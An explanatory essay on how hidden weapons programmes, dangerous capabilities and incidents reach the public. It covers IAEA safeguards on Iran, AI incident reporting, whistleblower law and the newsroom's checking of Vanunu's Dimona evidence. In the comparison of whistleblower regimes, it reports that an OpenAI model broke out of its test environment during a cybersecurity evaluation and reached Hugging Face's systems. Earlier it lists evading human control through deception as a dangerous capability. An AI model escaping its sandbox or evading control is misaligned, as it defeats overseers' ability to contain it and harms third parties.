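# How hidden weapons programmes, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents become public

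## What counts as a disclosure, and the routes it can take

Governments and companies sometimes keep dangerous capabilities or serious accidents secret. A state may build a hidden uranium plant, or a manufacturer may learn from its own research that its product kills people and not tell anyone outside the company. A disclosure is any act that makes such a fact known to people outside the organisation that holds it, and a public disclosure is one that anyone can read. Many disclosures are not public, because the person who speaks up tells only a regulator, a legislator or someone the fact has harmed.

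### Capabilities and incidents

An undeclared capability is something a state or company can do but has not announced or reported, whether or not a rule required it to. An incident is an event in which a hazardous system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside the limits set for it. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and they used the term for events that caused harm or could have. They distinguish incidents from hazards, which are conditions inside a system that can lead to harm only when they interact with the outside world.

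An undeclared capability resembles a hazard. It can exist for years while nothing happens, and as long as nothing happens there is no victim to complain. Iran received 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium compounds in 1991 and turned some of the material into metal in 2000. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), it acknowledged the shipment only in February 2003, after the supplier state had confirmed it. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes.)

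Incidents are usually harder to hide. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*), and the people who ran those machines didn't need an informant to find out.

The contrast has exceptions. A near miss leaves no victim, and large numbers of smokers fell ill before anyone could show why. An organisation may also not know what capabilities it has. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system in the United States, warns that new AI capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and go unnoticed for some time. A developer in that position has an undeclared capability but is not concealing it.

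The proposal takes its definition of dangerous AI capabilities from a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Many of the experts interviewed for the proposal thought such definitions were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report everything to avoid liability, or to withhold a report because they doubt the law will protect it.

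### When silence breaks a rule

Keeping a capability secret is a violation only if the holder had a duty to declare it. Nuclear law has the most developed duties of this kind. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards, a system of declarations and inspections through which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays out of weapons. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* calls a facility undeclared only if the state was obliged to notify the agency and did not, which is a narrower sense of the word than the one given above.

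Under the 1976 version of a rule known as Code 3.1, a state had to report a new plant 180 days before nuclear material first entered it. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment explains in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (2009) that this deadline gave inspectors too little time to prepare, so in the early 1990s the IAEA changed the rule to require states to report a plant as soon as they decide to build it. Iran accepted the new version in February 2003 but announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old one. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about a plant at Fordow, near Qom, for enriching uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or, taken further, bomb material.

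Iran's president called the plant "perfectly legal". Iran had argued that its parliament never ratified the new rule. Acton replies that parliament never ratified the old one either, and that no state may change these arrangements without the IAEA's consent. The IAEA took the same view in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). It considered Iran's silence until September 2009 inconsistent with its obligations, even if Iran decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, as Iran maintained.

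Iran was obliged to declare some of its earlier secrets but not others. PBS's *Has Iran Violated Its Nuclear Safeguards Obligations?* (2009) argues that Iran could legally build an enrichment plant at Natanz without announcing it, since the 180-day rule still applied to Iran at the time. The IAEA noted in its 2003 report that Iran had no duty to declare a heavy water plant at Arak or a Tehran workshop that made centrifuge parts. But Iran should have reported the 1991 uranium when it imported it. Anyone worried about an Iranian bomb would have wanted to know about all of these, which is a good reason to use "undeclared" in the wider sense.

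The rules for AI are much newer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies increasingly use their most capable models for their own AI research, with limited outside oversight. This internal deployment can begin before the public has heard of the model. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a large frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of those models, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives the interval as every three months. A developer not covered by this law, or by the comparable rules in New York and the European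 Union, can keep an equally capable model secret without breaking any of them.

### Who knows, and how the public finds out

Knowledge of a hidden danger is usually spread across several groups. Wei and Heim give the example of pesticides in the United States, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals each hold part of the evidence of harm. They think information about AI incidents may be scattered in a similar way. Each group that may know of a danger has usual routes for making it public, and there are common points at which the information stops.

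| Who may know | How they know | Routes to the public | Where the news can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder (leaders of the state or company) | They ordered the work or received the internal report | An announcement, a formal declaration, a technical report on a product, or an authorised leak | The holder chooses the timing and the wording |
| Insiders (staff, contractors, officials) | They did the work or saw the documents | A complaint to managers, a regulator or a legislator that later comes out; an account to a journalist | Fear of punishment; a recipient who does nothing |
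| Rival states | Spying, intercepted messages, satellites | An official statement, a briefing to an international body, or a leak | Publication may expose the source |
| Regulators and inspectors | Compulsory reports and site visits | Published findings, statistics, enforcement action | Confidentiality rules |
| Victims | They suffered the harm | Complaints, lawsuits, interviews | They may not know the cause |
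| Outside measurers (scientists, neighbours, independent evaluators) | Instruments, satellite images, tests of a product | Published measurements | They see only traces; contracts may limit what they publish |

Journalists are not in the first column because they seldom know the fact first-hand. They get it from someone who does, often through a leak. The legal scholar David Pozen classifies leaks by how far the leadership authorised them.

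In practice the routes overlap. In August 2002 the press reported that Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz. The report prompted the head of the IAEA to ask Iran's vice-president about the site the following month and to arrange a visit for October. During the visit, which was delayed until February 2003, Iran declared two enrichment plants there.

### Public disclosure and confidential reporting

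A regulator can know much that the public does not. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and sooner if people are in imminent danger of death or injury. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so residents have no right to copies under that act. State officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government.

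A confidential document can later become public. Both IAEA reports on Iran were marked for official use only and went first to the agency's board of governors. The board lifted the restriction on the 2003 report after 13 days and on the 2009 report after 11.

Confidentiality can also apply only to the reporter's identity. Wei and Heim distinguish open, confidential and anonymous systems by who can learn the reporter's name. An agency could publish a report's full contents and still withhold the name of the person who sent it.

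Some proposals use private reporting to allow time for a response. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes that whoever finds a dangerous AI capability should tell a coordinator in government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them, so that they have as long as possible to respond before the public hears. The proposal is based on practice in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw commonly warns the software's maker before publishing it.

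### Four measures of a disclosure

Disclosures can be compared on four measures: disclosure lag, accuracy, completeness and cost to the source. Fordow illustrates the first three.

Disclosure lag is the time from an event, or from when the holder learns of it, to public disclosure. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow became public in September 2009. Iran said construction had begun in the second half of 2007, a lag of about two years, but several member states told the IAEA that design work had started in 2006, which would make the lag about three years. Satellite images showed building at the site as early as 2002, but Iran maintained that its atomic energy organisation had taken over an existing emergency centre, so the images do not prove that anyone intended an enrichment plant at that time. The holder often has a reason to give a late starting date, which makes the lag look shorter.

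Accuracy is whether the disclosed information is true. Inspectors toured Fordow in October 2009 and confirmed that the plant matched the design information Iran had submitted. Completeness is how much of the relevant truth the disclosure contains, and Iran did worse on this. The IAEA still had questions about the plant's purpose and history, and concluded that the late declaration reduced its confidence that Iran had no other hidden plants.

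The IAEA draws a similar line between the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations. Inspectors can check correctness by weighing the declared uranium, but completeness is far harder to establish because they have to search for uranium the state left out. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, among states that had granted the agency wider access, the agency concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61 it could conclude this only about the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed.

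A disclosure can harm its source, meaning the person or body that makes it. An employee may lose a job or face prosecution, and an intelligence service may lose an informant. Outside researchers can face harm too. Bommasani and colleagues describe AI companies whose terms of service threaten independent safety testers with bans or legal action, and in March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for such work. When the likely harm is severe, fewer people will come forward, and those who do may wait longer or leave out details that could identify them.

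### The case for publication and the case against

People who know about a danger can protect themselves from it. Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco as a cautionary example. Strong public evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first compulsory warning on American cigarette packs, in 1966, was a single line, and Bommasani and colleagues judge that stronger warnings would have changed smoking habits more. In 1998 the four largest companies agreed to a settlement estimated to cost $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. Similarly, ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with considerable accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

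Publication also lets outsiders hold the owner to account. Journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm from a technology, so a report that goes only to a government office doesn't reach many of the people who could use it. But publication doesn't guarantee accountability. Critics use the term "transparency washing" for organisations that release information and change nothing. The tobacco case also supports these critics, because the companies managed to confuse the public about the evidence even though much of it was in print.

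The most serious objection is that a disclosure can spread dangerous knowledge. Wei and Heim accept that sharing details of security vulnerabilities carries risks, but maintain that people must share information about safety hazards if anyone is to learn from them. Bommasani and colleagues propose publishing the general nature of a risk and giving the specifics of a vulnerability first to those who can fix it. This works well for software, where a repair may take weeks, but less well for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous, because the details would have to stay private until countermeasures were ready, which may take years.

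Publication can also expose a source. A government that describes a rival's secret plant may show the rival how it found out, and a precise account from inside a company may point to the few employees who could have given it. Companies also argue that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues reply that a firm loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive material to the government alone, if the government keeps it secure.

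Disclosure may also start a race. When a state or company announces a new capability, its rivals learn that it is possible and that someone else has it, and they may hurry to catch up. This is plausible but hard to test, since rivals who merely suspect a secret programme may hurry too. Bommasani and colleagues expect publicity about safety practices to have the opposite effect, a "race to the top" in which companies compete to look responsible. Both could be true, because disclosing what a system can do is different from disclosing how its owner controls it. In their proposals for AI developers, Charnock and colleagues weigh the benefits and risks of disclosure separately for a model's capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance.

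## Where an insider can take a concern, and what the law protects

A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Most start with a manager or an internal hotline. Those who get no answer may go to the board, a regulator or a legislator, and a few talk to a journalist or publish what they know. The law often forbids employers from punishing people for raising a concern with a manager or a public authority, and lawyers call a report with this protection a protected disclosure. Protection for talking to the press is much rarer.

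In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting such laws, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that staff at AI companies can detect risks far better than a regulator could, because the technology changes quickly and few outsiders understand it. They cite figures from other industries, where whistleblowers expose 40 percent of fraud and internal audits expose 16.5 percent. Fraud breaks a law and usually leaves records, so these figures are a weak guide to how often insiders would catch an unsafe model.

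### Managers and the board

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects any employee who tells a superior, or a colleague with the power to fix the problem, about a suspected breach of the law. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage risk at a frontier developer when they report a grave enough danger, even if it breaks no law. A large developer must give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company and must provide monthly updates on its investigation.

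An internal report reaches the people who can fix the fault soonest, and it gives away no trade secrets. Many whistleblowers try this first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays awards for tips about financial wrongdoing, and about three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to settle the matter inside their company. But the SEC pays only when a tip leads to large penalties, so its figures leave out employees whose company fixed the problem and employees who gave up.

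The weakness of an internal channel is that the company investigates itself. Some staff at frontier developers have said in interviews that they don't understand or trust their employer's channel, and one expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using it. Outsiders can't easily check whether such fears are justified. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only one of six leading developers that had published its whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after criticism of the agreements it made departing staff sign. None of the six published figures on the outcomes of the reports it received. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, commits developers to inform workers of the policy every year but lets them decide whether to publish it online.

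An employee whose managers are the problem can take a concern to the board. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board oversee the internal channel, rather than executives or company lawyers, and that staff ideally be able to use it to reach the board directly. Directors can overrule a chief executive, which a compliance office usually can't. But directors answer to the company's owners, and a board that has already approved a product may not want to hear that it is dangerous.

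Nobody can say in general how long an insider should wait for an answer. Jack Poulson, a Google employee, spent about a month asking internally about a censored search engine the company was secretly building for China. He then resigned and spoke publicly. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that Koch founded to support insiders at AI companies, credits him with helping to end the project.

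### Regulators

Under SB 53, an employee can report a danger to California's attorney general or to a federal authority. Section 1102.5 is wider and protects reports of lawbreaking to any government or law enforcement agency. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive lets workers go straight to a public authority without telling their employer first. The European AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, takes reports through an online tool.

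A regulator may be able to demand documents and fine a company, and it can keep an employee's report confidential, which protects both the employee and the company's trade secrets. An employee who mainly wants the fault repaired may reasonably go no further than the regulator. But the regulator may not act. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comment on the draft of Bommasani and colleagues' California report, Bullock and Arnold (2025) recommended a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures. They warned that without one, there may be no clear chain of command for handling a report, and officials may ignore critical information. Ganz and Koch add that the agency needs technical experts who can evaluate what it receives.

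Delay is also a problem. The EU directive requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch want similar deadlines in American law because they think the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nothing will happen. In the EU, a missed deadline can also entitle the worker to go public.

### Legislators

Staff of US intelligence agencies have no protection if they publish secrets, so Congress is usually the last place they can lawfully take a concern. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within. The term includes breaches of the law and serious or flagrant problems in an intelligence activity, but not differences of opinion about policy. The inspector general has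 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first notify the agency's head and follow instructions for making contact securely.

The 1998 act contained no ban on reprisals. President Obama ordered one in 2012, and Congress wrote one into law in 2014.

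In August 2019 an employee used this procedure to file a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence did not send it to the committees, because Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The 1998 act gave the employee no way to challenge this in court. The committees learned of the complaint only because the inspector general told them it existed, and the administration released it in late September under pressure from Congress. Trump dismissed the inspector general in April 2020.

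Legislators can also help other insiders, because they can hold public hearings and change the law. Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents about harm from the company's products, and AIWI credits her testimony with directly shaping the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. But an individual legislator can't order a company to stop a release, and a public hearing exposes the witness. SB 53 does not name legislators among those who may receive a report, so it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as "a federal authority".

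### Journalists and open publication

Going to a journalist makes sense when everyone with the power to address the danger already knows about it and has done nothing, or when the public needs the warning to protect itself. American law protects private-sector employees least when they go to the press. SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect reports to managers and authorities, but neither lists the press as a recipient.

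Federal civil servants have more protection. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was removing marshals from overnight flights despite a warning about hijackings. The agency fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act excludes only disclosures that a statute forbids or that involve properly classified secrets, and the rule he broke was only a regulation. Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting public disclosure in the United States because, they argue, it would be unprecedented. MacLean's case shows that this is overstated, though it fairly describes the position of most staff at private companies.

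The EU directive protects workers who disclose a breach publicly if they first reported it to an authority, whether or not they had also told their employer, and no appropriate action was taken in time. Workers may also go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage could not be undone. They may do the same if they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing. The directive does not change the law on classified information.

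Insiders without legal protection can face severe penalties. Mordechai Vanunu, who revealed Israel's nuclear weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. The more likely risks for employees of AI companies are dismissal and a lawsuit, and many insiders ask journalists to withhold their names.

Employers can try to identify employees who disclose information. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal messages, email and documents, and used it to compare news articles containing leaked information with internal communications and identify which employees had seen that information. AIWI dates the case to February 2026. It compiled its account from public sources and did not ask the companies in its collection to corroborate them. If the account is accurate, the tool could quickly narrow the suspects to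 a short list, but having seen a document doesn't prove that someone leaked it. Such a search would also frighten employees who had leaked nothing, including some who might be considering a lawful report to a regulator.

Some insiders publish a warning without any documents. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, with a warning that AI could threaten human existence, spread widely online. Anthropic's chief executive then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, though this sequence doesn't establish that the resignation caused the essay. Such a warning gives the public a well-informed opinion but little it can check. An employee who has promised never to criticise the company may be unable to give one, even if it would reveal nothing confidential.

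### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI used to ask departing employees for that promise. Its non-disparagement agreement lasted for life, and people who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his equity at nearly $2 million, and AIWI says it was 85 percent of his family's net worth. He first described his decision on LessWrong, an online forum. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the agreements.

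The number of people who had signed is uncertain. AIWI repeats a LessWrong post's claim that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom were publicly confirmed as released. People who had promised not to speak could not easily correct that number.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate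 against people who made confidential information public after other routes had failed.

Some of this has since become law. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects, and requires the anonymous internal channel. Signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against people who report serious risks to the authorities. Senator Chuck Grassley's office cited the alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for a federal law in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and 22 groups wrote to the responsible committee in support.

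However, SB 53 bans contracts only where they would prevent the reports it protects. An agreement not to criticise a company publicly could still bind a former employee in California who wanted to write an article instead of a letter to the attorney general. SB 53 has no equivalent to the signatories' request about public disclosure, the most ambitious of the four.

### When the danger breaks no law

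The hardest problem in this field is the one raised in the letter, which is how to protect employees who warn about risks that are lawful. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report violations, which a court can judge by comparing what a company did with what a rule required. When no rule exists, the employee has to argue that something bad is likely to happen, and the employer can reply that its experts considered the risk and disagreed. Companies also worry that anyone who loses an internal argument could disclose confidential information and claim legal protection.

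Several American laws already protect people who report a danger even when no law has been broken. Bullock and Arnold list the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", a similar law in Illinois, and a railway law that covers hazardous conditions. These laws limit frivolous reports by requiring a reasonable or good-faith belief that the danger exists and, in most cases, that the danger be serious. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has protected reports of "substantial and specific" dangers for decades, and that courts have not made employees wait for a catastrophe before reporting.

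Bullock and Arnold also warn against protecting only reports that reveal a breach of the company's own policies, since a company could then reduce its exposure by adopting weaker policies. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by protecting risk staff who report a sufficiently grave danger, whether or not any policy exists. But other employees need a violation to report. SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework legally binding, so if the framework is vague, those employees have fewer violations to report.

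A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further. Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law was broken. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would also cover reports of security lapses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and would give people six years to bring a claim. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial summary, adds that a worker who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay.

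The four regimes compare as follows.

| Regime | Who has protection | What they may report | Who may receive it | Going public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence law | Staff and contractors of intelligence agencies | Breaches of law, mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Superiors, inspectors general, the intelligence committees | No protection for publishing secrets |
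| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, including former staff and contractors | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | The employer or a public authority | Protected under conditions |
| California's SB 53 | Staff in California who assess or manage risk at a frontier developer | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Superiors, colleagues able to act, the attorney general, federal authorities | Not protected |
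| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former staff and contractors of AI companies | A substantial and specific danger, a breach of federal law on AI, or a security lapse | Superiors, the Justice Department, Congress | The press is not a listed recipient |

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who had foreseen this, believed the model endangered the public, and told a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected her.

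Under SB 53, an insider's protection depends first on her job. If she assesses risk, she is protected only when she reports a danger that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must also come from one of the causes the law lists, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades control. An unreleased model that might break into one company's computers could easily fail to meet the damage threshold. If she works elsewhere in the company, she has to connect her concern to a violation, such as managers skipping a test promised in the published framework, or a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk. An engineer who only believes the framework is too weak has no violation to report.

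In Europe, her protection is uncertain because the model is unreleased. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that staff with contracts under EU law would have enforceable protection for reports about the AI Act from August 2026. The directive covers suspected breaches that are very likely to occur as well as those that have happened, which helps someone who wants to warn before a release. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so her employer could argue that the act does not yet apply. If her employer has signed the EU code, it has promised not to retaliate against someone who reports a serious risk from its models to the authorities, but that promise protects her less than a right she could enforce in court. If the act does apply and the danger is imminent, the directive would protect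 her if she went to the press, which none of the American regimes in the table would do.

The federal bill fits her case best, because it would cover her whatever her job title, would not require her to find a violation, and would let her go to Congress. If she worked on a classified model at an intelligence agency, intelligence law would also cover her concern, since it too requires only a substantial and specific danger. Intelligence agency staff have a broader right to report dangers that break no law than California gives most employees of AI companies, even though the agencies are the most secretive of these workplaces.

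The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026. The Senate had referred it to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, where it remained in June. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, although Legal 500 reads the original bill as already covering them. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop by objecting, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains.

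*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating additions to the defence bill at the start of December. If the protections don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, their supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next one, which will have Democratic majorities in both houses.

### What happened to people who spoke up

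AIWI has published the largest collection of AI cases discussed here. It reviewed more than 70 cases and chose 22. Six involve whistleblowers whose names are public, and the other 16 are anonymous reports that reached the press between March 2025 and February 2026. The six named whistleblowers are Kokotajlo, Poulson, Haugen, Lukasz Krupski of Tesla, Shane Jones of Microsoft, and Timnit Gebru, whom Google pushed out after executives blocked her research. All six raised their concerns internally first, and in each case the company changed something afterwards.

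AIWI's cases illustrate what can happen to insiders, but they don't show how often it happens or that whistleblowing usually works. AIWI drew them from public sources, so the collection leaves out concerns that a company quietly fixed or buried. A case is also more likely to become famous if it has an effect. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, and Koch helped write its guide to the law and the article about the federal bill as well, so the three sources are not independent.

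AIWI's claims about influence need similar care. It writes in one place that Kokotajlo's case influenced SB 53 and the federal bill, and in another that the direct link between his case and policy is unknown. The second statement is easier to defend because, although both measures address problems he helped to expose, lawmakers had other reasons to act.

The anonymous cases are mostly about how companies handle safety. In one, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days. In another, more than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. Six of the 16 cases concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is now far outpacing named disclosure. Sixteen anonymous cases in a year, against six named ones over a much longer period, suggest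 a change, but growing press interest in these companies or AIWI's choice of cases could produce the same pattern.

Evidence about retaliation comes mostly from other industries. In a 2010 study of alleged frauds at large American companies, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that 82 percent of the named employees who exposed a fraud said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The figure is based on the employees' own accounts and covers only frauds that became public, so it probably overstates the risk for someone who raises a routine concern with a manager. It is a better guide for someone about to accuse the company openly.

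Winning in court may not undo the harm a whistleblower suffers. Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and was then put under surveillance, according to AIWI. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but he has not found work since.

Staff at AI companies who raise concerns can lose equity as well as salary. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. They think courts would probably order a company to make up lost equity, but they want the law to require this explicitly. Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose their right to stay in the country, which makes it hard to pursue a claim. The guide recommends temporary permission to stay for those with a plausible case.

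Even under a strong law, the employee has to prove why the company acted. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to these objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and that coworkers draw their own conclusions from it. Ganz and Koch would shift part of the burden of proof to the employer. Their proposed law would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a protected report was retaliation. More generally, once an employee had shown that the report contributed to the punishment, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

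## How a newsroom tests an insider's account

A reporter who hears from an insider can't demand a company's documents or inspect its buildings, as a regulator often can. The source may be lying or may have misunderstood something real. The reporter may spread a falsehood if she publishes too early, but checking for too long leaves the source exposed while the danger continues.

### From first contact to publication

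A reporter usually begins by checking the source's job. Payslips, a work pass or former colleagues can show that the source was in a position to know what he claims. The employer could confirm the job fastest, but asking would reveal the source. Proof of employment rules out a stranger who made everything up, but it doesn't prove the account is true.

Next, the reporter interviews the source at length, going through the account claim by claim and asking whether he saw each thing, heard it from a colleague or worked it out. She needs his raw observations as well as his conclusions. A technician might say that his plant makes enough plutonium for ten bombs a year, but an expert can do little with that figure alone. If he also gives the flow rate through a pipe and the hours the plant runs, the expert can recalculate the total, and so can someone else decades later.

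Documents and photographs let other people examine the evidence without relying on the source's memory. But people can forge both, and a genuine photograph can come with a wrong explanation. Obtaining them may also be the most dangerous thing the source does, because copying a secret file is often a crime and leaves traces.

Independent experts can test whether the technical details fit together and ask questions that wouldn't occur to a reporter. They can seldom say more than that the account is plausible. A physicist who knows how plutonium plants work can tell whether a description of one is realistic, but he can't confirm the details of a plant he hasn't been inside. To go further, the reporter needs a second source who saw the same thing first-hand and didn't hear about it from the first. Few such people exist in a secret programme, and approaching any of them may give the story away.

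Before publishing, the reporter asks the accused to respond. The accused may correct an error or unintentionally confirm part of the story. But asking also alerts them to the story, and a government or company may use the time before publication to seek a court order or look for the source. Reporters therefore often ask late, which gives the accused less time to answer properly.

Editors also have to decide what to leave out. They may remove the source's name, details only that person could have known, or technical information that would help someone build the weapon. Each omission makes the article harder for readers to check. When the source is unnamed, readers have to rely on the newspaper's checks, so a good article describes those checks.

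### Vanunu and The Sunday Times

Mordechai Vanunu's account of Israel's nuclear weapons went through most of these checks, and researchers have since been able to re-examine the result. He was a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear research centre in the Negev desert, from 1976 to 1985. *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel’s Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021) reports that he secretly took about 60 colour photographs there on two consecutive nights in September 1985. He left Israel in January 1986 with the pictures and his notes.

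Peter Hounam, a reporter for The Sunday Times in London, flew to Sydney to meet Vanunu. The newspaper had embarrassed itself in 1983 by publishing forged Hitler diaries. According to Wilson (2012), in *British journalism's greatest ever scoops*, the paper was anxious to avoid another hoax, so it spent weeks checking Vanunu's information with nuclear scientists.

Hounam questioned Vanunu for nearly two weeks in Sydney, then took him to London, where the questioning continued for nearly three more. In Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam remembers him as careful and candid about what he, as a technician, did not know. His candour was encouraging but not conclusive, since a skilled liar could also admit ignorance.

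The Sunday Times asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, to interview Vanunu and look for scientific flaws in his account. *Revealed* (1986), the newspaper's article, quotes Barnaby's conclusion that the details were accurate and that Vanunu had clearly worked on the processes he described. Theodore Taylor, who had designed early American bombs and later ran the Pentagon's weapons tests, studied the photographs and a transcript. He thought there should no longer be any doubt that Israel had been a nuclear weapons state for at least a decade. Other scientists, who held sensitive jobs in Britain's nuclear industry, agreed but asked the newspaper not to name them.

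This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of experts suggests. They were all judging Vanunu's words and pictures, so none was a second source. They could recognise a real plutonium plant from his description, but had no independent way to find out how much plutonium it had made. The article did cite a retired American official with his own knowledge of a different matter, who confirmed that Israel's prime minister had ordered nuclear devices to airbases during the 1973 war.

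Israel confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona and had lost his job there in a round of cuts. But it refused to comment on the evidence, in keeping with its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons.

A week after publication, Francis Perrin, a source with separate access who had led France's atomic energy commission from 1951 to 1970, told the paper that France had built Dimona's secret underground plutonium plant as well as its reactor. MERIP, a research organisation that covers the Middle East, recounts his admission. Perrin could confirm that the plant existed, but he had left office too early to know much about its output in the 1980s.

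### What the delay cost

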